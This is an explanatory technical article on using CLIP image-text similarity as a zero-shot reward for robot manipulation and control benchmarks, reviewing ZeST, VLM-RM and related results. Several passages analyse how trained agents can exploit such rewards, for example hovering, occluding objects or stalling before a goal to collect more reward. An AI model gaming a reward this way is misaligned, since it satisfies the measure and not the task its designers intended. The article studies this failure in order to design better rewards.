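# Zero-shot CLIP rewards for robotic manipulation and simple control goals

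## How a match between image and text becomes a reward

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a pair of neural networks that score how well an image matches a piece of text. OpenAI published it in 2021, mainly for recognising what photographs show. That same year, researchers began using its scores as rewards for training robots and simulated agents, although CLIP had not been trained for this purpose. The user types a goal such as "the cabinet drawer is fully open", a camera films the robot, and the score for how well each frame matches the sentence serves as the reward. The approach is *zero-shot*, meaning that CLIP gets no training examples from the task. If it worked reliably, users could describe a goal in one sentence instead of laboriously programming a reward.

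### Rewards, and the trouble with writing them

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step, it receives an observation, here a camera frame, and takes an action, such as moving a gripper two centimetres to the left. The scene changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions, in these experiments a neural network. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over one attempt (an *episode*). Later rewards usually count a little less, with a reward *t* steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is just below 1. The learning algorithm only adjusts the policy to increase the expected return, so the user has to specify any goal through the reward.

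Programmers normally write that reward by hand. *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language* (Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell, 2022) gives a typical example from a block-stacking task, in which the reward is 1 when a yellow block is within a set horizontal and vertical distance of a red one, and 0 otherwise. Computing this reward requires the true coordinates of both blocks. A simulator has these in memory, but with a physical setup somebody has to build a system that recovers them from camera images, which is hard to do outside a laboratory.

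Hand-written reward rules can also contain mistakes. A reward only approximates what the programmer wants, and training finds whatever behaviour makes it large. An arm rewarded for bringing its gripper close to a drawer handle may learn to hover beside the handle and never pull. *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* (Cui, Niekum and colleagues, 2022) describes detailed scripted rewards as "prone to exploitation" for this reason. *Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) still calls writing step-by-step rewards labour-intensive and error-prone. CLIP offers a way to avoid specifying coordinates, but it doesn't obviously prevent exploitation, since an agent can exploit errors in a CLIP score just as well as errors in a programmer's rule.

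### How CLIP learned to match

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, gathered 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text, and trained two networks on them together. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, its *embedding*. The text encoder turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. The measure of match is the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

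$$c(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

The training task was to work out which caption goes with which image. Radford and colleagues fed in *N* pairs at a time, with *N* = 32,768, and computed the similarity of every image to every caption. Only *N* entries in that *N* × *N* table belong to true pairs. With $I_n$ and $T_n$ for the embeddings of the *n*-th image and its caption, the loss (the quantity that training makes small) is

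$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{c(I_n,T_n)/\tau}}{\sum_{m=1}^{N}e^{c(I_n,T_m)/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{c(I_n,T_n)/\tau}}{\sum_{m=1}^{N}e^{c(I_m,T_n)/\tau}}\right]$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct caption for image *n*, out of all the captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability of the correct image for caption *n*. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities, and training adjusts it along with the networks.

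This loss only compares similarities with each other. Adding 0.1 to every similarity in the table leaves each fraction unchanged, so training doesn't determine what number a perfect match should get. In practice, the numbers are low and close together. In *Modest-Align*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran CLIP on four large collections of captioned images. In COCO, the best matched of the four, the average similarity was about 0.30. About 87 percent of its pairs fell between 0.25 and 0.35, and none reached 0.5. People wrote those captions for those photographs, so there is no reason to expect a robot's camera frame and a typed goal to score higher.

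A narrow range of similarity scores is harmless when CLIP matches images with captions, the task it was trained on. Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100. At that value, if two images' similarities to a caption differ by 0.03, the closer image is $e^{3}$, or about 20, times as probable a match. The usual reward formula omits the temperature, so the same difference changes the reward by only 0.03.

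### One turn of the training loop

The plain CLIP reward at step *t* is the cosine similarity between the current frame $o_t$ and the goal $g$:

$$r_t=\cos\big(\text{image embedding of } o_t,\ \text{embedding of } g\big)$$

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used exactly this formula with a sentence as the goal. Mahmoudieh and colleagues had started from nearly the same thing, a dot product of the two embeddings. *MARVL* (2026) describes the CLIP score as a common choice for an extra reward on top of the task's own. The loop of Rocamonde and colleagues runs like this:

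1. Before training starts, encode the goal sentence once and store its vector.
2. Let the current policy choose an action, carry it out in the simulator and render a frame.
3. Shrink and crop the frame to CLIP's input size and run it through the image encoder.
4. Take the cosine similarity between the frame's vector and the stored goal vector, and record it as the reward for that step.
5. Update the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, then go back to the second step.

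CLIP's weights never change. The encoder processes frames in batches. Rocamonde and colleagues used batches of 3,200 when they trained a simulated humanoid for 10 million steps.

Speed matters with that many frames. Zhang and colleagues timed a small CLIP model at about 5 milliseconds per frame. Their alternative, in which a larger vision-language model first writes a description of the scene, took about 2 seconds per frame. Scoring 10 million frames one by one would take about 14 hours with CLIP and about 230 days with the alternative.

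### What a few hundredths are worth

Suppose a robot arm must push a block onto a mark, and CLIP scores a frame 0.22 when the block is far from the mark, 0.24 when it is near and 0.27 when it is on the mark. These scores are invented, but they are ordinary values for CLIP by the measurements of Liu and colleagues. If the score is the reward at each step, then over a 100-step episode without discounting, an agent earns 27 for keeping the block on the mark and 24 for keeping it near. An agent that leaves the block far away still earns 22, which is 81 percent of the maximum.

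The ordering is right, and in principle that is enough, because the learning algorithm maximizes reward and 27 is more than 24. But the margin between nearly done and done is only 0.03 per step, so anything else in the picture that shifts the score by that much can erase it. If the arm hides the block from the camera and lowers the score by 0.03, the reward for the finished task drops to 0.24, the same as for the unfinished one. If a patch of light on the table adds 0.03, the reward for the unfinished task rises to 0.27, and the agent gains nothing by finishing.

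A disturbance is damaging when it depends on what the agent does. Random flicker with a typical size of 0.03, independent from frame to frame, shrinks to about 0.003 in the average over 100 steps, which leaves the margin detectable. A lamp that stays on throughout training and shifts every score equally changes no comparison. An arm, however, obscures the view precisely when it is handling the block, and an agent that can raise its score by holding the arm at a particular angle will tend to learn that angle.

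In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained agents to follow written instructions in three game-like worlds, using artificial reward models with deliberate faults. Agents ended with lower scores when the model rewarded wrong behaviour than when it failed to reward right behaviour. The researchers also found that cosine similarity is prone to rewarding wrong behaviour, since trajectories kept high scores when played backwards or paired with a negated instruction. Their tasks were long sequences of navigation and their models had extra training, so the size of the effect does not carry over to moving a block on a table. The mechanism does carry over, because an agent keeps searching after a missed reward but has a reason to stop after a false one.

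The large common part of the score causes another problem when episodes can end early. If the episode in the block example stops as soon as the block reaches the mark, an agent that gets there at step 20 collects about 5, while an agent that stays beside the mark for all 100 steps collects 24. Because the reward is positive at every step, the agent earns more by not finishing the task. For the plain CLIP reward to favour the right behaviour, an experimenter has to keep the episode running after the block reaches the mark or subtract something from the score.

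### Goals in words, goals in pictures

Because CLIP also turns images into vectors, the stored goal vector can come from a picture instead of a sentence, and the loop stays the same. Cui and colleagues compared goals given as a photograph of the robot's own scene with the task already done, an image from the internet, a hand drawing, and a sentence. They also tried a *difference score*, which compares the change in the robot's frames since the start with the change the user asks for.

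These goals take very different amounts of effort to specify. To photograph the finished task in the robot's own scene, a person usually has to do the task first, which, as Cui and colleagues note, defeats the purpose of having an autonomous robot. A photograph can also be too specific. Mahmoudieh and colleagues give the example of a goal picture with a red chair next to a plant with a yellow flower. A robot that only has to find a chair by a flowering plant may then pass over a blue chair beside a red flower. A sentence covers both scenes and takes seconds to type, but it leaves the exact arrangement open and relies on CLIP to connect words like "open" or "on top of" with the right pixels.

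There is also a technical difference, because every term in the loss compares an image with a text and none governs how similar two images should be. Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cross the Gap* that this makes CLIP's image-to-image similarities unreliable. They tested this on search tasks across more than fifteen datasets. In image-to-image search, converting the query image into a vector from the text encoder gave better results than comparing the images directly, and similar conversions also improved text-to-text search.

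That is weaker evidence against goal images than it seems, because searching a varied collection for pictures of the same kind of thing is different from comparing two frames taken by one fixed camera. The two frames show the same table, walls and robot, so much of the difference between them comes from the task. Mistretta and colleagues do give a firm reason not to compare raw similarity scores for text goals with those for image goals. CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of its vector space, so a similarity of 0.3 to a sentence doesn't mean the same thing as a similarity of 0.3 to a picture.

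Results count as evidence about zero-shot rewards only if they come from *off-the-shelf* CLIP, which has the weights its makers released, rather than *fine-tuned* CLIP, which has been trained further on data from the new setting. Mahmoudieh and colleagues tested both. Their fuller method generates captions about the positions of objects in the robot's own images and trains a CLIP-style model on them, so its successes show what that extra data can do. Huang and colleagues also trained their models further, on recordings of expert play. Other methods keep the released weights but change the reward formula. Zhang and colleagues, for example, subtract a penalty for resembling the first frame. These methods are still zero-shot, but their results don't show how well the plain reward works.

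### Peak, slope and learning

Every trial of the idea tests at least one of three things: whether the score peaks at the goal, whether it rises on the way there, and whether an agent can learn from it.

The peak is the easiest to check, because it only requires scoring stored frames, without any training, to see whether the finished ones score highest. *MARVL* includes a coarser check on five simulated tabletop tasks, scoring frames from each task against the instructions for all five. Matching pairs should score clearly higher than the rest, but with the original CLIP they barely do. Telling a drawer task from a window task should be easier than telling an open drawer from a nearly open one, so this result suggests that the reward may not peak at the finished state, though it doesn't test that directly.

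If the score is high only at the goal, the agent has to reach the goal by chance before the score can guide it. Some hand-coded rewards work this way, such as the stacking reward that stays at zero until the blocks are in place, and they can suffice if the agent succeeds by chance often enough. A score that rises as the agent approaches the goal gives guidance much earlier. Zhang and colleagues tested whether their score rises this way, using frames from the start, one-third point, two-thirds point and end of six successful episodes. The score rose in 13 of the 18 steps from one frame to the next, and the last frame scored higher than the first in all six episodes. The score rose at every step in only two episodes.

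The penalty for similarity to the first frame inflates these figures. It is largest at the start, when that similarity is exactly 1, and almost any change in the picture will shrink it. All 6 of the direct comparisons and 6 of the 18 steps begin from that frame, so part of the rise comes from the scene looking different, whatever the goal is.

The most important test of a score is whether an agent can learn from it, which can only be found out by training one. Success in training can still be misleading. In CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart balances a pole, the episode normally ends when the pole falls. Rocamonde and colleagues point out that any positive reward will then teach the agent to balance, because it collects more reward the longer the pole stays up. An agent trained on a CLIP score would therefore pass the test whatever the goal sentence described. The researchers removed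 the early ending before running their own test.

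## Ranking stored frames: can CLIP recognise a finished task?

Cui and colleagues ranked stored frames by CLIP's score to test whether the score peaks at the goal. They applied their framework, ZeST (zero-shot task specification), to a simulated kitchen, videos of people opening things, and furniture assembly. In the kitchen, CLIP often recognised a finished task when given a goal image, but did no better than chance when given a sentence describing the goal. On the real videos, it did much worse than two encoders trained without captions.

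### Scoring the frame or scoring the change

ZeST has three interchangeable parts: an encoder $\psi$, a choice of what to compare, and a measure of similarity $\alpha$, which is either cosine similarity or the straight-line distance between two vectors (L2). Let $X_0$ be the first frame of an attempt, $X_t$ the current frame, $G_f$ the finished state the user wants and $G_0$ the user's example of the unfinished state. The raw score compares the current frame with the goal:

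$$\phi^{\text{raw}}=\alpha\big(\psi(X_t),\,\psi(G_f)\big)$$

With CLIP as the encoder and cosine as the measure, this is the plain CLIP reward. The difference score compares two changes:

$$\phi^{\text{delta}}=\alpha\big(\psi(X_t)-\psi(X_0),\;\psi(G_f)-\psi(G_0)\big)$$

For this, a user supplies two pictures, such as one of a closed microwave and one of an open microwave. The subtraction is meant to cancel visual differences between the user's kitchen and the robot's.

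Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for the setting and one for how far a door is open. The robot's kitchen starts at (3, 1) and is now at (3, 2), with the door half open. The user's photographs show another kitchen, with the door closed at (0, 1) and open at (0, 3). The raw cosine with the goal rises from 0.32 to 0.55, but it would reach only 0.71 with the door fully open because the settings differ. The difference score compares the change in the robot's kitchen, (0, 1), with the change between the photographs, (0, 2). These point the same way, so the score is 1.0.

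But the door is only half open. Opening it fully, to (3, 3), leaves the difference score at 1.0, because the cosine depends only on the direction of a change. The L2 distance, by contrast, would fall from 1 to 0. The cosine score is also undefined on the first frame, because nothing has changed yet and the formula divides by the length of the robot's difference, (0, 0). Anyone using the score as a reward has to choose a value for that step.

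In an example from Cui and colleagues, the score nevertheless climbs steadily as a robot opens a cabinet, plausibly because other things in the picture change too. If we add a third number for the arm, and the arm has moved by 1, the half-open door gives a change of (0, 1, 1) and a score of 0.71, while the fully open door gives (0, 2, 1) and 0.89. But if the arm returns to its starting position while the door is half open, the score rises to 1.0, higher than the score for the fully open door when the arm has moved.

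Researchers in image generation were already using the same subtraction in 2021. *StyleGAN-NADA* (2021) compares two ways of steering an image generator with CLIP. Moving each picture towards a target text consistently failed to produce meaningful results. Matching the change between pictures to the change between two texts gave the best images when combined with a technique for freezing parts of the network. *DiffusionCLIP* (2021) lists susceptibility to adversarial attacks among the faults of the first method, meaning that a picture can score well without showing what the text describes. An agent in training is in much the same position as the generator, because it also searches for whatever scores well.

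### A kitchen, three encoders and two measures

The main experiment used Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen in which a robot arm opens doors and turns knobs. Cui and colleagues took policies that could already do the tasks and added varying amounts of random noise to their actions, which produced a mix of successes and failures. They tried all four kinds of goal, taking the same-scene images from the simulated kitchen. In a test with internet images, they had fifty goal samples per task, and averaging over several of them gave a smoother score and usually a better ranking. The number of samples needed varied by task, so one downloaded photograph will not always be enough.

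CLIP was compared with two other models, ResNet50 and MoCo. ResNet50 was trained to classify the labelled photographs in the ImageNet collection, and MoCo was trained on ImageNet without the labels. Cui and colleagues report that ImageNet has 15 million images and CLIP's training set has 400 million. Only CLIP could take a sentence as the goal, because the other two models don't accept text.

The *top-25 success rate* is the easier of the two measures to interpret. It is the share of the 25 highest-scoring stored frames that show the finished task. Picking frames at random gives the share of finished frames in the whole collection, which ranges from 4.9 percent for one of the knobs to 33.4 percent for the sliding door and averages 11.4 percent.

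The other measure, *dataset total variation*, takes in all the frames. With $D$ for the collection, $\mu$ for the number of finished frames, $\phi_i$ for the score of frame $X_i$, and $I(X_i)$ equal to 1 for a finished frame and 0 otherwise, it is

$$\text{DTV}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{X_i\in D}\left|\frac{I(X_i)}{\mu}-\frac{\phi_i}{\sum_j \phi_j}\right|$$

An ideal score would spread its total evenly over the finished frames and give the others nothing. Its total variation would then be zero, so lower is better. CLIP had the lowest total variation of the three encoders for every kind of goal. Averaged over the encoders, the difference score with cosine similarity did best for goal images, and the difference score with L2 distance did best for sentences.

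However, total variation penalises the raw score for its narrow range of values, even when the order is perfect. Suppose 10 of 100 frames are finished, and CLIP gives 0.27 to each finished frame and 0.22 to every other. The ranking is perfect, but the sum before dividing by $|D|$ is 1.76, only slightly below the 1.80 it would be if all 100 frames had the same score. Part of the difference score's advantage on this measure may therefore come from a wider spread of values, so the top-25 rate is the better guide to whether CLIP recognises the goal.

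### Goal images in the kitchen

Cui and colleagues ranked frames from one task at a time, and then from all the tasks mixed together. The mixed test is harder because an open microwave counts as a mistake when the user asked for an open cabinet. These are the average top-25 success rates, in percent, for the difference score with cosine similarity:

| Goal given as | CLIP, one task | MoCo, one task | ResNet50, one task | CLIP, mixed | MoCo, mixed | ResNet50, mixed |
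|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-scene images | 90.8 | 86.8 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 33.3 | 35.3 |
| Internet images | 60.7 | 43.3 | 29.9 | 37.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Drawings | 41.9 | 29.3 | 24.8 | 16.7 | 10.7 | 19.7 |
| Sentences | 9.8 | – | – | 0.0 | – | – |

The choice of encoder matters little when the pictures show the same kitchen and the frames come from a single task. MoCo, which has no language training, comes within four points of CLIP. When the tasks are mixed, CLIP leads by a wide margin with same-scene images and internet images but falls slightly behind ResNet50 with drawings. Its lead with internet images, where the other two encoders find almost nothing, is more useful because a user can download a picture of an open microwave instead of opening the robot's microwave to take one.

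Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With internet images and one task at a time, CLIP reached between 77 and 92 percent on the doors and the microwave, but only 13.3 and 17.7 percent on the two knobs, where random choice gives 4.9 and 10.9 percent. A turned knob changes few pixels, but the amount of change doesn't fully explain the results. For the microwave, Cui and colleagues plotted CLIP's score against the pixel difference between frames and found that large differences did not go with high scores.

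Many of the results are exactly 0 or 100 percent. In the mixed test with same-scene images, CLIP scored 100 on four tasks, 64 on another and 0 on one of the knob tasks. Neighbouring frames of one attempt look almost the same, so the 25 top-ranked frames are likely to be right or wrong together. An average over six tasks therefore reflects little more than six separate outcomes, and a gap of a few points between encoders is not meaningful.

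The paper's text lists five tasks: two burner knobs, the microwave, a hinged door and a sliding door. Its tables have six because they include a left door and a right door, which are probably the two halves of the hinged cabinet. If so, the cabinet counts twice in every average. Counting it once lowers CLIP's single-task result with internet images from 60.7 to 56.7 percent and its result with sentences from 9.8 to 6.4 percent, which doesn't change the overall pattern.

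The single-task results above are labelled SGSD and the mixed ones SGDD, and there are two further conditions, DGSD and DGDD. The paper never defines these abbreviations. The last two letters evidently separate the single-task collection from the diverse one, and the first two must describe some difference in the goals, perhaps one goal against several. With same-scene images, CLIP's rate falls from 90.8 percent in SGSD to 17.5 percent in DGSD, below both ResNet50 (32.4) and MoCo (27.4). In DGDD, CLIP gets 15.1 percent with same-scene images and 7.6 percent with internet images. The figures that made ZeST look strong therefore come from the two more favourable conditions, SGSD and SGDD.

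The best-known result is a "14-fold increase in performance" over random guessing. Cui and colleagues repeat it on their project page without saying what kind of goal it refers to. In the paper, it applies to goals given as internet images, tested on the mixed collection, which pools the frames of five tasks. If the score of 37.0 percent is 14 times chance, then chance is about 2.6 percent, roughly what the 11.4 percent chance rate becomes after pooling. When the goal is a sentence, the score on the same collection is zero.

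A rate of 90.8 percent would be good for a search tool, but it is weaker evidence that the scores would work as a reward, because the frames came from policies that knew the task, made mistakes to varying degrees, and weren't trying to raise the CLIP score. An agent in training may find high-scoring poses that no stored attempt contains. The top-25 rate also excludes lower-ranked frames, so it doesn't show whether the score rises on the way to the goal. Cui and colleagues then used the scores for learning from stored attempts, with some success, but the ranking results don't show whether an agent could learn from the scores by trial and error.

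The choice of tasks also favoured CLIP. Cui and colleagues limit their method to tasks where success changes how an object looks, such as opening a door, and exclude those where it only changes where the object is. This rules out pushing a block onto a mark, a standard exercise in robot learning, because the block looks the same ten centimetres away. The researchers also had trouble with the robot's arm blocking the view, and with camera angle and cropping.

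### Why sentences failed

Sentences are the easiest goals to give, but in the kitchen CLIP did no better with them than random choice. The single-task average was 9.8 percent, against 11.4 percent for random choice, and most of it came from one task, the right door, at 46 percent. The other five tasks averaged 2.6 percent, where random choice would give 12.6. For the sliding door, a third of all frames show the finished task, but only 4 percent of CLIP's top 25 do. If these scores were used as rewards, the highest rewards would mostly go to frames where the task is unfinished.

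The test may have understated how well sentences work as goals, because Cui and colleagues had found L2 distance best for text goals, but their results tables appear to use cosine similarity throughout. They also tried an easier test in which any matching action counts, so opening a cabinet can stand in for opening a microwave. Sentences averaged 18.0 percent on this test, with 100 percent on one knob, 8 percent on the sliding door and zero on the other four tasks, which looks more like one lucky match than understanding.

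The *modality gap*, the separation between image vectors and text vectors in CLIP, is an obvious but poor explanation of the kitchen results. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) attributes the gap to the two encoders starting in different narrow regions of the space before training and the contrastive loss then keeping them apart. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still describes a pronounced gap as common in models of this type. But the difference score subtracts one text vector from another, which would remove the gap if it were a fixed shift added to every text vector, so something must be wrong with the direction that is left over.

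*Do Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Encode Object States?* (Newman, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP on 25,735 frames from instructional videos in which things get sliced, melted or fried. CLIP had to choose the right description of each frame from ten. It named the right object 92 percent of the time and the right state 61 percent of the time. When the wrong answers included close alternatives, such as "solid chocolate" for a frame of melted chocolate, the rate for states fell to 41 percent, which is still about four times chance. But a plot of the text vectors showed that the descriptions clustered by object, with different states of the same object almost overlapping. Subtracting the vector for "closed microwave" from the vector for "open microwave" in such a space would leave a very small vector, which might not point towards openness.

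The findings of Newman and colleagues fit the kitchen results well, although their collection leaves out reversible changes like opening a door, and choosing among sentences for one image is a different task from choosing among images for one sentence. They also plotted image vectors for raw and cooked bacon and saw no clear separation there either, which seems to conflict with CLIP's success with goal images. Camera differences probably explain the discrepancy. Their frames come from many different videos, while the kitchen frames share one scene, so the state of the door accounts for much more of the difference between the kitchen frames.

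Can text pick out a state at all? *Robotic State Recognition with Image-to-Text Retrieval Task of Pre-Trained Vision-Language Model* (2024) reports that it can, with some help. The method there compares the current image with several sentences at once, and an optimiser sets the weight of each sentence using a small set of example images. A robot could then tell whether a transparent door was open, whether a tap was running and even whether a kitchen was clean. With vectors of length 1, a weighted sum of similarities equals a single comparison with a weighted sum of the text vectors:

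$$\sum_k w_k\,(v\cdot T_k)=v\cdot\sum_k w_k T_k$$

Here $v$ is the image vector, the $T_k$ are the sentences and the $w_k$ are their weights. The optimiser is in effect searching for a better goal vector than any one sentence provides. Its success means that CLIP's image vectors contain information about the door's state, but that a single typed sentence is a bad way to extract it. The method is also no longer zero-shot, because somebody has to collect the examples for each new goal.

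Newer models that answer in words have a milder form of the same problem. Ukai, Kurita and Inoue (2025), in *STATUS Bench*, tested eight of them on 404 pairs of video frames that differ mainly in the state of one object. In one task, the model gets a description such as "a fully opened door" and has to pick the matching frame, which amounts to ranking two frames. Guessing gives 50 percent. GPT-4o got 71.5 percent and the best open-weight model, Qwen2.5-VL, got 60.9. In a companion task, the model sees one frame at a time and picks the description, and most errors came from giving the same answer for both frames. When Ukai and colleagues instead compared the model's confidence across the two frames, it got both right in 74 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing under that rule. This means the last layers of the network contained at least some of the visual difference that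 was missing from its answers.

### Real videos and furniture

Cui and colleagues also ran a test outside the simulator, using Something-Something, a collection of short clips of everyday actions that people filmed with hand-held devices. They chose clips of people opening seven kinds of object, from drawers to washing machines, in which the camera shakes and hands block the view. All the goals were images, either frames from other real clips or computer renderings, and the researchers repeated each test ten times with a different goal image each time.

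The order of the encoders reversed. In the easiest setting, with real frames as goals and one kind of object at a time, CLIP's top-25 rate was 47.1 percent, against 89.7 for ResNet50 and 89.6 for MoCo. With all the objects mixed, the rates fell to 6.0 percent for CLIP, 49.1 for ResNet50 and 54.7 for MoCo. Cui and colleagues describe CLIP here as only marginally better than guessing. The abstract of their June 2022 version calls the pretrained models "surprisingly effective" in both simulated tasks and real-world datasets, which is true of the models as a group but not of CLIP.

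The researchers don't explain the reversal. Text cannot be the cause, since no goal was a sentence. One possible cause is that CLIP's loss never compares two images with each other, as Mistretta and colleagues point out, while MoCo's training consists of such comparisons. But ResNet50's training doesn't compare images either, and it did just as well as MoCo. CLIP had also been the best of the three at matching images in the kitchen. Another possibility is that ResNet50 and MoCo were matching clips by their general appearance. Their lead shrinks to about eight points in the DGSD condition, where they reach 52.0 and 51.0 percent, compared with 43.7 for CLIP. If that condition uses more varied goals, as its label suggests, a good part of the lead came from goals that closely resembled the frames in the pool.

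Using renderings as goals also narrowed the gap between CLIP and the other models. CLIP's rate barely changed, at 48.9 percent, while ResNet50's fell to 52.0 percent and MoCo's to 63.9 percent. This is consistent with CLIP's lead with internet images in the kitchen, but it gives no reason to prefer CLIP for real footage, where it came last in each of these comparisons.

In the last experiment, Cui and colleagues tested whether the score could show when each step of assembling a table was complete. They used real assembly videos and simulated attempts, and plotted CLIP's similarity to each subgoal over the course of the simulated attempts. Average similarity rose from the first subgoal to the last, which they attributed to the finished table containing all the earlier stages. The curves showed no clear jump when a part was attached, and the researchers concluded that finding subgoals would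 need a more complex method. This is a serious shortcoming for a reward, because an agent most needs a signal that it has completed a stage when the task is long.

Assembly is still hard for much larger models. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested whether 13 models could tell if a robot had succeeded, using recordings of 2,197 attempts from fourteen sources. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model classifies correctly. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, where guessing gives 0.50. Models were close to perfect when an object had visibly moved, but none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success depends on whether two parts really touch. When a recording was ambiguous, they tended to label the attempt a success, the kind of error that Huang and colleagues found more harmful to learning.

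## Simple control benchmarks: pole, pendulum and car

CLIP's score is easiest to use as a reward in a few classic control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart or driving a car up a hill. In these tasks, a single object moves in front of a fixed camera, and one frame shows everything the goal depends on. Three research groups have trained agents to balance the pole with a CLIP reward. The car reached the hilltop only after researchers redrew the scene with realistic textures.

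### An upright pendulum

Mahmoudieh and colleagues first scored a series of pendulum images against the phrase "inverted pendulum", meaning one that stands upright on its pivot. The score rose as the pendulum approached upright from either side. The same check failed for a goal about two objects being close together, because the score dipped at the image where they were closest.

They then trained agents on a harder version, the double inverted pendulum, in which a cart has to balance a pole that bends at a joint in the middle. Averaged over three random seeds, agents trained on the plain CLIP reward did slightly better than those trained on the hand-coded reward. Mahmoudieh and colleagues attribute this to chance. They speculate that the hand-coded reward did worse because its designers meant it for agents that read positions and speeds directly from the simulator, and nobody had tuned it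 for agents that learn from images.

That explanation is plausible. The hand-coded reward is a fixed bonus for staying up, minus penalties for distance and speed. A single frame doesn't show speed, so an agent that sees one frame at a time loses points for something it can't observe. But three runs with each reward are too few to establish that there is a real difference. If the two rewards were equally good, all three CLIP runs would beat all three of the others one time in twenty, and a slight lead in the averages is weaker evidence than a clean sweep.

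A bigger problem is that if a fall ended the episode, any positive reward would have taught the agent to stay up, as already described for CartPole. A fall does end the episode in the standard version of the task, and Mahmoudieh and colleagues don't mention changing this. The fixed bonus for staying up also only makes sense under that rule, since otherwise every agent would collect it at every step.

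One comparison run suggests that the CLIP reward did more than favour survival. Mahmoudieh and colleagues also trained an agent on a curiosity reward, which is higher when the agent reaches situations it can't predict. That reward should favour survival too, but the agent had some trouble with the task. The researchers think the pendulum's hard-to-predict swinging led to misleadingly high rewards. A run with a constant reward would have been a better control.

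### Score curves for a pole and a car

Rocamonde and colleagues removed the early endings from both of their control tasks, CartPole and MountainCar, so their results are easier to interpret. In MountainCar, a car sits in a valley, and its engine is too weak to drive straight up to the flag on the right-hand hill. The car has to roll back and forth, gaining height with each swing.

Before training anything, the researchers plotted CLIP's score against the pole's angle and the car's horizontal position, the quantities that matter most in their respective tasks. They made the MountainCar plot twice, once with the default graphics and once with textures added to the mountain and the car. They used the first goal sentences they thought of.

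| Task | Goal sentence | Score curve | Trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | "pole vertically upright on top of the cart" | Highest when upright, well shaped around it | 100% success |
| MountainCar, default graphics | "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag" | Highest roughly at the flag, poorly shaped elsewhere | Failed |
| MountainCar, realistic textures | The same | Well shaped with regularization | 100% success |

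The regularization in the last row is an optional change to the formula, which Rocamonde and colleagues call *goal-baseline regularization*. The user adds a second sentence for the ordinary state of the scene, such as "a car in the mountain", and the method moves each image vector $\mathbf{s}$ part of the way towards the line $L$ through the two text vectors before comparing it with the goal vector $\mathbf{g}$, which removes some of the detail that has nothing to do with the goal. With all vectors at length 1, the reward is

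$$r=1-\tfrac{1}{2}\left\|\alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{g}\right\|^2$$

where $\alpha=0$ gives back the plain CLIP reward and $\alpha=1$ keeps only the position along the line.

Regularization made little difference to the CartPole curve. *VLM-RM* (Lindner, Tan and colleagues, 2023), a summary of the same work, adds that CartPole worked without regularization or tuning, so it counts as a success for the plain reward. The result for textured MountainCar is less clear. Its curve became well shaped when the researchers combined textures with regularization, and the agents succeeded at "most" values of $\alpha$.

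Each agent trained for 3 million steps. Without the early endings, every CartPole episode lasted 200 steps, even if the pole fell. According to the appendix, the agent instead receives a negative reward for dropping the pole and a positive one for reaching the flag. Using those rewards in training would have revealed the task to the agent, just as the early endings did. They are more likely the environment's own rewards, used to measure success, because the main text describes the learning algorithms as taking their rewards from CLIP "instead of from the environment".

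In MountainCar, the researchers also made the goal a state that the car can't leave. This removes the incentive, described earlier, to stop short of a goal that ends the episode. It also makes the task a little easier, because the simulator detects success and holds the car in place, so the agent doesn't have to learn to stay at the top.

### A peak in the right place and no way up to it

The default MountainCar curve peaks roughly at the flag, so an agent that maximised it perfectly would probably drive there. But the agent starts in the valley and random driving seldom reaches the flag, so at first it can learn only from the scores near its starting point.

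Suppose an episode lasts 200 steps and the scores, invented for this example, are 0.22 in the valley, 0.25 at a spot a little way up the slope, 0.21 just above that spot, and 0.27 at the flag. A car that stays at the 0.25 spot throughout earns 50. A car that spends 100 steps swinging its way up, at an average of 0.22, and the other 100 at the flag earns 22 + 27 = 49. Staying at the lower spot therefore earns more, even though the flag has the highest score. In a long enough episode, going to the flag would earn more, but the agent would have to reach it to discover this, and the lower scores just above the 0.25 spot discourage it from climbing further.

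CartPole requires much less of the score. The pole normally starts almost upright, so the agent gets close to the highest reward from the first step and only has to learn which actions lower the reward. The score needs to peak at the goal and slope down just around it. Irregularities further away matter less, since a good policy never goes there.

With textures and strong regularization, the MountainCar reward curve came to resemble the slope of the hill. If the resemblance holds on both sides of the valley, this reward is unusually helpful because it increases as the car climbs in either direction, and the car builds up speed by swinging higher on both sides.

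Rocamonde and colleagues also report that CLIP's scores correlate highly with the true rewards. Their measure is the *EPIC distance*, which compares two reward functions without training an agent. In tasks where each state either is or isn't the goal, it reduces to

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation, taken over a chosen set of states, between CLIP's score and a label that is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. A distance of 0 means perfect agreement.

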